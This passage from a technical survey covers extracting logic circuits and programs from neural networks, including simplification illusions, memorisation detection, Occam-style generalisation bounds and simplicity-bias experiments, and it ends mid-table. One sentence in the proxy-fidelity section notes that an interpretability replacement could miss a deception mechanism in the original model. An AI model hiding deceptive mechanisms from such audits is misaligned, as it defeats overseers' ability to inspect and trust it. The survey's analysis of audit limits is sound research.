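The score also depends on which parts of the network are assumed to represent each value in the circuit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows a value to be spread over many neurons, and describes a perfect match as unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. *PLOT* (2026) still scores the share of matching pairs among those evaluated. Even a perfect score does not rule out other circuits, as the work on XOR networks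 showed. Because 1,000 inputs form a million ordered pairs, researchers usually test a sample, so the sampling limits above apply here too.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones. They trained small two-layer attention networks on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The networks had to predict a closing bracket that came at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

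They simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- Projection keeps only the main directions of variation in the keys and queries, which reduces each list of 32 numbers to as few as four.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the nearest of a fixed set of typical ones.
- One-key attention puts all the weight on the key with the highest score.

The first two depend on data, and Friedman and colleagues fitted them to 1,000 training sequences. The third does not.

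| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Projection or clustering | One-key attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | 100% | close match | close match |
| New arrangements | almost 100% | less accurate than the original | close match |
| Nesting deeper than in training | about 75% | less accurate than the original | slightly more accurate than the original |

With four numbers per key and query, the projected network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but deviated considerably on new ones. Someone who judged the original by the projected network would underestimate how well it generalises, while someone who judged it by the version with one-key attention would overestimate its performance on deep nesting.

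The projected networks often picked an opening bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, which suggests that they still captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the exact depth. At depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, a projection to eight numbers failed in cases where the original network succeeded. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but the simplification can still lose a feature that accounts for little of the variation, even if the network needs that feature for unusual inputs.

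The second experiment used networks with four layers of four attention heads, trained to predict the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues projected one head at a time and counted only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified network agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head by keeping 16 of 64 numbers reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. That head seems to copy earlier text, which requires finding an exact position.

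Agreement did not fall on two kinds of unfamiliar input: Java code with deeper nesting, and commands that used a familiar verb in new combinations. It fell only slightly on a third kind, longer commands.

Although none of these stand-ins is a logic circuit, two of the simplifications resemble steps in Li and colleagues' tweet circuits. Those circuits give tokens a limited number of states and select keys instead of weighting them. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time and warn that simplifying everything at once could have larger effects.

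### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

Later work treats this as a general problem with replacement models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls it the proxy fidelity problem and lists it as unsolved. Many researchers now study a language model through a replacement whose parts are easier to name. The replacement may produce the same outputs with a different algorithm, so it may have extra mechanisms or be missing some of the original's. The original could therefore contain a mechanism for deception even if a search of the replacement finds none.

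Subnetworks taken from the original network are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues report that these subnetworks typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. The parts left out may handle edge cases, which a test on ordinary inputs would rarely include.

Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as one way to test a replacement, or to train it to match the original more closely. For an extracted logic circuit, that means swapping the outputs of individual gates and making the same swaps in the matching values in the network. A decision tree fitted only to the network's labels has no such matching values, so this test cannot support a claim about how the network works inside.

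### Rarely used signals as a sign of overfitting

A circuit that passes all these tests also reproduces whatever the network has memorised. Chatterjee and Mishchenko wanted to detect memorisation without any held-out data, for example when a customer buys a model and all the known examples are public. Their method works on a model compiled into gates:

1. Run the training examples through the circuit and count how often each gate outputs 0 and how often it outputs 1.
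2. Call a value rare if it occurs in at most a chosen number of examples.
3. Run the examples again, but flip every rare value before passing it on to the next gates.
4. Measure how far the accuracy on the training examples falls.

A lookup table, for example, has one signal per training image, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. Flipping these rare 1s to 0 stops the table from recognising any image, so its accuracy falls to chance. A circuit that relies on patterns shared by many images should lose much less accuracy.

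Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested three MNIST networks of the same design. One was trained on randomly shuffled labels, so it could not learn anything that carries over to new images.

| Network | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Fall after flipping values seen at most 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 2 passes through the data | 97% | 97% | 1.4% |
| Correct labels, 100 passes | 99.90% | 98.24% | 20% |
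| Shuffled labels, 300 passes | 91.27% | 9.73% | 45% |

The order matches the gap between training and validation accuracy, but not validation accuracy. The first network has the smaller fall, yet it is less accurate on new images than the second. Flipping random signals instead of rare ones did not distinguish the two networks.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that even the network trained on shuffled labels found patterns shared by several images, instead of working like a lookup table. For 54,094 of the 60,000 training images, no gate took a value unique to that image.

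The result depends on how the circuit is built as well as on the function it computes. Suppose the examples are the eight combinations of a, b and c, and the correct label is a. The circuit "a" has no value that occurs only once. But the same function can be built as an OR of four ANDs, one for each row where a = 1, and each AND outputs 1 only on its own row. Flipping those four values makes the circuit output 0 on every row. In the experiments, using different multipliers or banning XOR gates changed the size of the fall, but the order of the three networks stayed the same when their circuits were all built the same way.

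Comparisons between different kinds of model were unreliable. A random forest trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy more slowly than the first network in the table, which had hardly overfitted. A dishonest seller could also hide a lookup table in a decision tree whose tests split the examples evenly, because few of its signals would be rare. Chatterjee and Mishchenko have no theoretical bound that links the loss of accuracy to error on new data.

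The same counts are useful for checking whether the circuit agrees with the network. If a gate never outputs 1 on the test sample, the check doesn't cover how the circuit behaves when that gate outputs 1.

### What to report about an extracted circuit

A reader who has to judge someone else's circuit needs at least the following:

- Agreement: the share of matching labels, overall and for each label, with the number of inputs and a confidence limit or a proof. The report should also name the exact version of the network. Li and colleagues, for instance, compared their circuits with networks rounded to eight-bit numbers.
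- Accuracy: the figures for circuit and network on the same inputs, and how often each was right when they disagreed.
- Size: the number of gates and the gate set, plus any tables or other networks that produce the input bits. A five-gate circuit whose inputs come from a language model is not a five-gate classifier.
- Inputs tested: where they came from, whether anyone used them to fit or choose the circuit, and the results on at least one unfamiliar source.
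- Inputs left free: which combinations the minimiser could label as it liked, whether they are impossible or merely absent from the data, and how often new inputs fall among them.

Claims about the network's inner workings also need intervention results, along with a statement of which gates were matched to which neurons. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several random seeds, comparing it with simple baselines and reporting the failures. If unseen combinations are common, an extra circuit output can warn the user when an input falls on a truth-table row left free.

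## Why a smaller circuit might generalise, and what the bounds promise

A circuit can match its network perfectly and still misclassify new inputs, because the network may misclassify them too. One reason to expect better from small circuits is that there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any would fit a thousand examples by chance while misclassifying a large share of other inputs. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987), named after the maxim that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

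### Counting the short circuits

A circuit that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, of labelling 1,000 random examples correctly. But a search goes through many circuits, and one could fit by luck. In the code used earlier for weighing gates against errors, a gate takes 4 + 2 log₂(inputs + gates) bits. Ten gates on 16 input bits then take about 134 bits, so there are at most 2¹³⁴ such circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴⁰. The chance that any of them is wrong on 10% or more of inputs and still fits all 1,000 examples is at most the number of circuits times the chance for a single circuit, or about four in a million.

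The general bound follows in three steps:

1. A circuit with error rate ε fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Allow a total risk δ of being misled, and give each circuit of L bits the share δ/2ᴸ. The shares add up to at most δ if no codeword is the beginning of another.
3. Set e^(−εm) equal to δ/2ᴸ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every circuit that fits all m examples therefore has an error of at most

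(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The next table works this out for δ = 0.05 and 16 input bits.

| Gates | Bits | Error limit with 1,000 examples | Examples for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 2.9% | 290 |
| 10 | 134 | 9.6% | 960 |
| 30 | 451 | 31.6% | 3,160 |
| 100 | 1,770 | none | 12,300 |

For 100 gates and 1,000 examples, the formula limits the error rate to 123%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to 10% requires about seven examples per bit, or roughly 100 per gate. A complete truth table for 16 inputs has 65,536 bits, so the same limit would require about 454,000 examples, seven times the number of possible inputs.

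The table assumes that the number of gates was chosen in advance. If it wasn't, the code must also include that number. For ten gates, this takes seven bits in a common scheme and raises the limit from 9.6% to 10.1%.

The bound holds for all circuits at once, so it applies to a circuit no matter how we found it. It also uses the length of the circuit we have, so we don't need to find the smallest one, which is often impossible. Blumer and colleagues showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis is enough for efficient learning.

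The bound is a weak way to measure error, because a circuit of any size that makes no mistakes on about 30 held-out examples also gets a limit of 9.6%. The bound is more useful when no examples can be held out, and for explaining why a fitted circuit should work on new data.

### Circuits that make training errors

Most extracted circuits get some of their examples wrong. Li and colleagues, who converted the tweet classifiers, state the version for this case in an appendix. With probability at least 1 − δ, every circuit's error is at most

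training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The square root makes this version much looser. For a ten-gate circuit that fits all 1,000 examples, it gives a limit of 21.9%, compared with 9.6% from the first formula.

The three circuits compared earlier by message length come out as follows, with the better of the two formulas for each.

| Circuit | Message length | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gates, 20 errors | 185 bits | 14.0% |
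| 30 gates, no errors | 461 bits | 31.6% |
| 3 gates, 100 errors | 512 bits | 22.0% |

The first circuit is best on both measures, but the order of the other two depends on the measure. The 30-gate circuit may well be a better classifier than the one with 100 errors, because the limit is only on how badly a circuit could do.

The tweet circuits lie far outside any such guarantee. The DistilGPT2 circuit with score comparison takes 47.9 Mbit, and Li and colleagues fitted it on 3,032 tweets, which is almost 16,000 bits per tweet. The square root comes to 74, when any value above 1 is already empty. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.7 billion tweets. Li and colleagues observe that shorter rules have a tighter guarantee, but they don't calculate it for their circuits. (Bounds for language models are informative only with much more data per bit.)

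The table of starting states takes up nearly all of the 47.9 Mbit. The version in the appendix assumes that such a table does not depend on the examples, so its bits would not count, but in the actual conversion the table did depend on them. Even the remaining tables alone take 0.37 Mbit, which makes the square root about 6.5 before counting any of the rules.

Another obstacle is that the 3,032 tweets, all of which the network labelled correctly, are not a random sample of the tweets the circuit will be used on. The test set gives a much better guarantee. One of the three DistilGPT2 circuits was right on 66.2% of 1,421 test tweets, so with 95% confidence it is right on at least about 63% of new tweets from the same source.

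### Fixing the code before seeing the data

The proof assigns each circuit its share of the risk before the examples are drawn, so the code must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone could take any circuit that fits 1,000 examples, even a lookup table, and give it a one-bit codeword. The formula would then give an error bound below 0.4% for that circuit.

Choosing among a few codes is harmless if you include the choice in the length. For example, someone who tries eight gate sets and keeps the one that gives the shortest result has to add three bits to that length, which raises the limit by 0.2 percentage points.

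The choice of input bits can raise the limit much more. *GateWatch* uses labelled examples to select features of a language model. Naming 16 features out of 16,384 takes about 180 bits, more than describing the ten gates that read them. If the selection used the same 1,000 examples, the limit for the ten-gate circuit rises from 9.6% to 22%.

Snyder and Vishwanath's capacity measure depends on a form chosen after training. An alternative is the length of the whole extracted circuit in a code fixed in advance. Their six linear tests have 18 constants, which take 288 bits at 16 bits each. If the rounded circuit fitted 1,000 examples, its error on new examples would be at most about 20%, provided the code included the form "an OR of six tests" from the start.

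### From the circuit to the network

The bound covers the circuit, and an auditor may want to know about the network. Wherever the network is wrong, either the circuit is wrong too or the two give different labels. Hence

network's error ≤ circuit's error + disagreement.

Measuring how often the circuit and the network disagree doesn't require labels, so any realistic inputs will do. If a ten-gate circuit fits 1,000 labelled examples and matches the network on 1,000 further inputs, the circuit's error is at most 9.6% and its disagreement with the network is at most 0.3%. The network's error is therefore at most 9.9%, with 90% confidence because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of failing.

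With an exact conversion, the disagreement is zero, so a network with a million weights that computes the same function as a ten-gate circuit has the circuit's limit of 9.6%. A small circuit could therefore explain why a large network generalises. The argument fails for the tweet circuits, which already disagree with their networks about 30% of the time.

The first formula also applies to a circuit fitted to the network's labels instead of the correct ones, but it then limits how often the circuit disagrees with the network. Examples are easy to get in this case, because the network can label as many inputs as needed. A circuit of 100 gates that matches the network's labels on 100,000 inputs disagrees with the network on at most 1.2% of inputs from the same source.

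### Is simplicity doing the work?

The proof requires only that there be few short circuits, not that they be simple in any ordinary sense. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) makes this objection with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose we list all possible rules in a fixed order and keep only those at position m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules, most of them enormous. For m = 5, the position has 2,185 digits, so writing the rule down takes about 7,000 bits. Yet if one of the 168 rules fits all the examples, the same argument limits its error to 0.8%, far below the 9.6% limit for ten gates.

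We can similarly pair every ten-gate circuit with a different hundred-gate circuit and swap their codewords. The chosen hundred-gate circuits then take 134 bits each, the ten-gate circuits take about 1,770, and the theorem still holds. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, attacks the standard justification by proving a parallel theorem. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee these bounds give.) *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* says that both his "anti-Occam" algorithms and the original ones depend on the choice of representation.

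Domingos argued against Occam's razor in 1999, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) counts him and Herrmann among those who used formal results to do so. The paper itself defends the razor with qualifications, treating simplicity as a property of a class of hypotheses rather than of a single hypothesis. On this view, "all circuits of at most ten gates on these 16 inputs" is a simple class, and the simplicity of one circuit matters only because someone chose to search that class.

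The usual reply to the objection is that small circuits and short programs often fit real datasets, whereas none of the 168 giant rules will. Those rules would have an excellent guarantee only if one of them fit. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data are strongly biased towards low complexity, and his co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson defended a preference for simple solutions again in 2025. If they are right, a code that gives short codewords to small circuits will probably suit real data, although no theorem about counting can prove that it will.

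Generalisation depends on this assumption. If every function of 16 bits were equally likely to be the correct one, the labels of 1,000 different examples would be coin tosses, and no method could predict the other labels better than chance. Even a ten-gate circuit that fitted the whole sample would, on average, get only half of the other rows right. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the chance that some ten-gate circuit fits 1,000 coin tosses is at most 2¹³⁴/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁸⁶⁶. Finding a circuit that small that fits is therefore strong evidence that the correct function was not chosen at random in this way.

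Two other limits keep the bound from fully justifying Occam's razor. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* points out that the razor is supposed to lead to the truth, while the theorem is about prediction, and that a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one when there are too few data to fit the correct one well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis, in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), warn that the original papers and textbooks make it easy to mistake the results for a justification of the razor. They also note that the results assume independent examples and error-free labels.

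A rule with a lower guaranteed limit on its error can still have a higher error. When the examples omit the row where a is false and b and c are both true, the correct rule, a OR (b AND c), shrinks to "a". The smaller rule gets the lower limit, even though it is wrong on the missing row.

### Data from a short program

If a simple rule does produce the correct answers, a theorem can establish in advance how many examples are enough. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) prove such a theorem for ReLU networks in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. (This is Sourav Chatterjee, not the Chatterjee who worked with Mishchenko.) They assume that a short program computes the correct label from one or more whole numbers between 1 and N. The programming language has variables, loops, simple if-statements, addition, subtraction, comparison and multiplication by a constant.

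Their proof has three parts:

1. For every such program there is a ReLU network that gives the same output on every allowed input. A loop becomes one block of layers repeated B + 1 times, where B is the largest number that occurs while the program runs. A counter cancels the block's effect once the loop should have ended.
2. This network has a short description. The code writes out weights in binary and has a symbol for "repeat this k times", so a million identical blocks take little more space than one. For a program with S statements and V variables, the length is at most a constant times S³V² log B.
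3. The shortest network that fits the examples cannot be longer than this one. There are few networks that short, so the counting argument applies.

The error of the shortest fitting network is then at most of the order of S³V² ln B / n for n examples. Chatterjee and Sudijono's main example is recognising prime numbers. Their program checks whether any product i × j equals the input. (As printed, it outputs 1 for numbers that are not prime, but reversing the output doesn't affect the argument.) For a fixed program, the error shrinks like (ln N)/n. Since only about one number in ln N is prime, a classifier that always answers "not prime" has an error of about 1/ln N. Learning to recognise primes therefore takes many more than (ln N)² examples.

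For N = 1,000,000, (ln N)² is about 191, but the bound also includes the factor S³V². The printed sketch has seven statements and seven variables, which makes this factor 16,807, and the products it computes can reach N². Even if the unknown constant were 1, the bound would need about six million examples to guarantee beating a rule that always answers "not prime", which is more than the million numbers in the range. The guarantee becomes informative for larger ranges. On the same assumptions, about 26 million examples would be enough for N = 10¹². Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful analysis could reduce the powers of S and V, because most of the weights in their networks are zero.

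The theorem concerns the shortest network that fits the data, which ordinary training does not search for. It shows that choosing this network would lead to good generalisation, but leaves open whether ordinary training has a similar bias towards simplicity.

Chatterjee and Sudijono also consider the case where a share ρ of the training labels is corrupted and the network has to fit them all. Its error is then of the order of ρ plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. They cite a related result for the smallest network of binary threshold neurons that fits such data, which is closer to a logic circuit. With many examples, that network's error is roughly ρ if the corruption is random, and ρ ln(1/ρ) in the worst case. For 5% wrong labels, that is about 5% and 15%, so fitting the noise increases the error, but the network still does better than guessing.

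### Why a short program can have a large circuit

Learning can succeed or fail depending on whether functions are described as circuits or programs. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) compare the two in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, using Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) to represent programs. A program of fixed length can compute the parity of any number of bits, but a circuit needs a connection to every bit, so its description grows at least as fast as n log n for n bits.

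A chain of XOR gates that computes the parity of 1,000 bits takes about 25,900 bits to describe in the code used above, and we would need about 180,000 examples to bound its error at 10%. If a program that computes the same function took 500 bits, 3,500 examples would be enough.

The gap reflects a real difference between choosing the shortest circuit and choosing the shortest program, not just a weakness of the bound. If the number of examples is well below n, some circuit with fewer than n gates and inputs fits them all, so the shortest circuit is also this small. It therefore ignores at least one input bit. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the circuit's answer, so the circuit is right on exactly half of all inputs. Pinon and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks that do not reuse weights. The shortest program, by contrast, succeeds with a number of examples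 that doesn't depend on n.

Circuits have no comparable advantage over programs. A program can consist of a circuit simulator followed by a circuit's description, so the shortest program is at most a constant longer than the shortest circuit description. But for a ten-gate circuit, that constant may be far larger than the description.

How much programs can gain depends on how long they may run. With no practical time limit, the advantage in examples can grow exponentially with n. For programs that run in about nᶜ steps, the advantage provable with this kind of bound is at most on the order of nᶜ log² n. The gain for parity is almost linear, and whether larger gains are possible is an open question. Pinon and colleagues prove that if larger gains are impossible, then P ≠ NP, which is a major unproven conjecture in computer science.

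Much of the difference comes from repetition. Chatterjee and Sudijono's repeat symbol lets a network's description use loops, much as a program does. The repeat instruction mentioned earlier for parity would do the same for descriptions of logic circuits. The bounds would hold for these shorter descriptions as long as the instruction was part of the code before anyone saw the examples.

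## Tests of the idea on small tasks

How well small circuits predict new data depends on the function that produces the data. A function of seven input bits has a truth table with only 128 rows, so researchers can choose the function, train a network on some rows and check its answers on all the others.

### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) started with untrained networks that had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output bit. They set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which Boolean function the network computed each time. Networks of this size can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) Boolean functions of seven bits.

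Some functions came up again and again, although two draws would almost never give the same function if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for about 1.1% of draws.

The frequent functions were all simple by a Lempel–Ziv measure, which uses the same principle as file compression. It reads the output column of the truth table from left to right as a string of 128 bits, and cuts off a piece each time it reaches a pattern that has not occurred before. More pieces mean a more complex function. In a standard version of this count, a function that copies one input bit has three or four pieces, the parity of all seven bits has 13, and a random function has around twenty. Parity takes only six XOR gates, so the measure can rank functions differently from a gate count. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues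 also found that the frequent functions tend to have short Boolean expressions.

They then trained the network on functions of different complexity. Its error on unseen rows rose with the function's complexity, and it generalised poorly on random functions, as any method must.

### Weakening the preference for simple functions

These results fit the idea that networks generalise well because they prefer simple functions, but some other property of networks could be responsible. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this by varying the strength of the preference through the spread of the initial weights. A larger spread makes complex functions more likely in networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1, but hardly affects the preference in ReLU networks.

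The experiment used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons and compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 rows until it made no errors on them, and was then tested on the other 64. This was repeated from 1,000 different starting points. The comparison also included a learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training rows.

| | Spread 1 | Spread 8 | Random choice |
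|---|---|---|---|
| Error on simple functions | lowest | much higher | about 50% |
| Error on very complex functions | high | high | about 50% |
| Complexity of the function found | usually below the target's | usually above the target's | almost always high |

The larger spread weakens the preference for simple functions but doesn't remove it. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Each of the simplest functions therefore has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with about 1% for the most common function in the ReLU networks.

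Complex functions are so numerous that they can outweigh even this strong preference for simple ones. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows like 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function shrinks like 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what happened with a spread of 1. If the probability shrinks only like 2^(−K/2), the functions at one level of complexity are together about a million times as likely as those 40 bits simpler.

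A larger spread also changes how a network responds to small differences between inputs, and may change how training proceeds, so the comparison does not isolate complexity. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends in the results without modelling training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of untrained networks at that level by the chance that the best functions there fit the training rows. The match with the trained networks suggests that most of the difference comes from which functions random weights make likely before training.

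Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 small colour photographs also made more errors on new images when their initial weights had a larger spread.

### A direct limit on complexity

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues set a maximum complexity and discarded every function above it. The learners now had 100 training rows, which they usually could not fit if the maximum was below the correct function's complexity. Error on the remaining rows was lowest when the maximum equalled the correct function's complexity.

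Raising the maximum further increased error in proportion to the maximum for the learner that picks at random, as the bounds in the last section suggest. It hardly changed error for the network with a spread of 1, because that network rarely learned complex functions even when the maximum allowed them.

These results suggest that a size limit on a surrogate circuit matters most when the fitting program isn't already biased towards small circuits, and that a limit below the complexity of the correct function makes the surrogate worse. Nobody knows that complexity in advance, so the limit has to be chosen using validation data.

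### Circuits learned from part of a truth table

Entrants in the 2020 contest of the International Workshop on Logic & Synthesis (IWLS) had to build circuits of limited size that predict the missing rows of a truth table. The contest used 100 functions, each with one output bit. *OPTDTALS* (2024) later used the same functions to test a method based on decision trees. It sorts them into 50 from arithmetic, 30 from irregular logic such as parts of a processor, and 20 from machine learning. The arithmetic functions include comparing two numbers of up to 100 bits and finding the middle bit of a product.

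As a baseline, *OPTDTALS* used ABC to build circuits that reproduce every training row exactly. These circuits were huge and overfitted. The decision trees were more accurate overall than one contest team's entry, but slightly less accurate on irregular logic. ABC's circuits were built differently from the others, as well as being larger, so their failure shows that fitting every row exactly can lead to overfitting, but not how much of the overfitting is due to the number of gates.

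The comparison functions also show that a small circuit can predict well without being correct. Suppose a circuit receives two random 100-bit numbers, compares only their first seven bits, and gives a fixed answer if those are equal. It is wrong on only one pair in 256 overall, but it is wrong half the time on pairs that are close together.

### A circuit learner against trained networks

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared circuits with ordinary neural networks trained on the same rows. Their method builds a circuit from small pieces:

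1. Estimate the influence of each input bit, meaning how often flipping it changes the label. The estimate uses pairs of examples that differ only in that bit.
2. Choose the K bits with the most influence, group the examples by the values of these bits, and take the majority label in each group.
3. Minimise this small truth table with Espresso. Tied and empty groups are don't-cares.
4. Mark the examples that the circuit gets wrong, and repeat the process with the marks as labels. An XOR joins each new piece to the circuit, so the piece flips the answers that it identifies as wrong.

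In Ghoukasian and Kratsios's test, the correct labels come from a random truth table over a few of the input bits, and the other bits have no effect. They report results after up to 20 pieces. They also convert each circuit into a ReLU network that gives the same label on every row, and compare it with a ReLU network of the same depth and width trained in the usual way. The next table shows average accuracy over 20 runs. Its last column gives the accuracy of Espresso applied once to all the input bits, with every unseen row left free.

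| Input bits (relevant) | Training rows | K | Circuit built from pieces | Trained ReLU network | Espresso on all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (8) | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| 12 (6) | 1,000 | 4 | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 76.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 23 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| 12 (8) | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% | 77.8% |
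| 15 (8) | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% | 65.1% |
| 15 (8) | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% | 83.9% |
| 20 (15) | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| 20 (8) | all | 6 | 91.8% | 100% | did not finish |
| 21 (10) | all | 8 | 90.4% | 100% | did not finish |

For functions of 12 and 15 bits, the test covers the whole truth table, including the training rows. These rows make up almost a quarter of the table for the 12-bit functions, so accuracy on new rows is somewhat lower than the reported accuracy.

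The circuit built from pieces is more accurate than the trained network in four of the eleven settings. Its clearest win is 99.3% accuracy against 72.7%, but there K is set to eight, the exact number of relevant bits, which someone with real data would not know. With that K, the method only has to find the eight bits and fill in a table of 256 rows. A sample of 1,000 examples misses about 2% of the rows, and guessing gets half of the missed rows right, so the expected error is about 1%. The measured error is 0.7%.

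In most of the other settings, K is smaller than the number of relevant bits, and the circuit does worse than the network when there are plenty of examples. With 23 input bits, the sample also contains too little information to choose the circuit's bits. For each input bit, a sample of 4,000 rows out of 8.4 million contains, on average, only about one pair of examples that differ in that bit alone. In the last two settings, the network and the circuit were trained on every row, so these results measure how well each reproduces a known table.

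The pieces need to use the right bits as well as being small. With 15 input bits and 4,000 examples, using randomly chosen bits instead of the most influential ones lowers accuracy from 83.8% to 59.5%, even though K is still six.

The last column supports the preference for small circuits more strongly than it supports Ghoukasian and Kratsios's method. Espresso on all the bits was at least as accurate as the trained network in eight of the nine settings where it finished. With 23 input bits, it was given about one row in 2,000 and still reached 100% accuracy, though it took almost ten minutes, compared with 45 seconds to train the network. Espresso does little more than shorten a formula that fits the examples, so the preference for short formulas must explain most of its success.

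These functions suit Espresso, however, because any function of eight relevant bits has a sum of products with at most 128 ANDs of at most eight literals, no matter how many irrelevant bits the input has. With 15 relevant bits, the random truth table has 32,768 rows, and none of the three methods gets far above 50%. A learner given the positions of the 15 relevant bits could reach about 82% with the same examples by memorising the rows it had seen and guessing the rest.

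### A few neurons take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) followed a single network during training to see whether it became simpler as it learned to generalise. The task was to compute the parity of three of the 40 input bits. Two XOR gates are enough to do this, but the network has to learn which three bits matter. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

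The network soon got every training example right while its accuracy on new ones stayed near chance. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%, a pattern known as grokking. Merrill and colleagues measured how many neurons the network was using at each point. They removed neurons in order, smallest incoming weights first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The number left fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

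Training included weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need. Shortly before the jump, the weights of the few final neurons began to grow quickly while the others kept shrinking. The final neurons had little effect on the predictions before the jump but determined them afterwards.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that these subnetworks work much like a sum of products. A design with one neuron for each combination of the three bits uses eight neurons, and a variant uses six. The number of neurons is weak evidence that the subnetworks work this way, because other designs also compute the parity, such as four neurons that each detect one combination whose parity is 1, plus a neuron with a constant output.

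Merrill and colleagues also describe a four-neuron network that adds up the three bits. Training never produced it, so a network can generalise perfectly without being the smallest that could do the task. The test set had only 100 examples, however, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

The timing does not prove that having fewer active neurons improved the predictions. Weight decay could have caused both, and the network computes different functions before and after the jump. The earlier, larger network is also not necessarily a plain lookup table. In a second experiment, attention networks learned to add pairs of numbers. Before the jump, their accuracy on new pairs matched the share of those pairs that they had seen in reverse order during training, so they had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before they learned to add.

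### Programs from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract short programs instead of circuits, and they do so from recurrent networks. These networks read a list one element at a time and keep a hidden state, a group of numbers that they update with the same function at every step. The method works as follows:

1. Search for a small network that gets every test example right.
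2. Simplify its weights without changing its answers, for example by rounding those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and give each cluster a label made of bits or whole numbers.
4. Write the update as a table over these labels, and find a short formula for it.
5. Put the formula into a Python program that loops over the list.

When a network adds two binary numbers, its hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of the carry and the latest digit of the sum. The new digit is the XOR of the two input bits and the old carry. The new carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1. The program contains this rule only once, but a circuit for ten-digit numbers needs a copy for each digit.

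The clusters have no labels, so the method tries every assignment of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three bits allow 40,320. Four bits would allow about 2 × 10¹³, so this search works only for very small states.

Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that the networks had not learned perfectly. They tested the method on the remaining 62 and extracted a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples. It failed on 13 of the 32 that the extraction method solved, so the two together solved 43.

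The lists in these tasks have 10 or 20 elements, so solving a task does not by itself show that the program works on longer lists. For binary addition, it is enough to check the eight possible combinations of the two input bits and the carry. A program that handles all eight correctly is right for numbers of any length. Tasks with whole numbers are harder to check this way, because a longer list can produce hidden states that never occurred in training, such as a running total larger than any that occurred in training.

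### Circuits of different sizes from one network

The tests differ in what they compare and in how simple the correct function is.

| Test | Correct function | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
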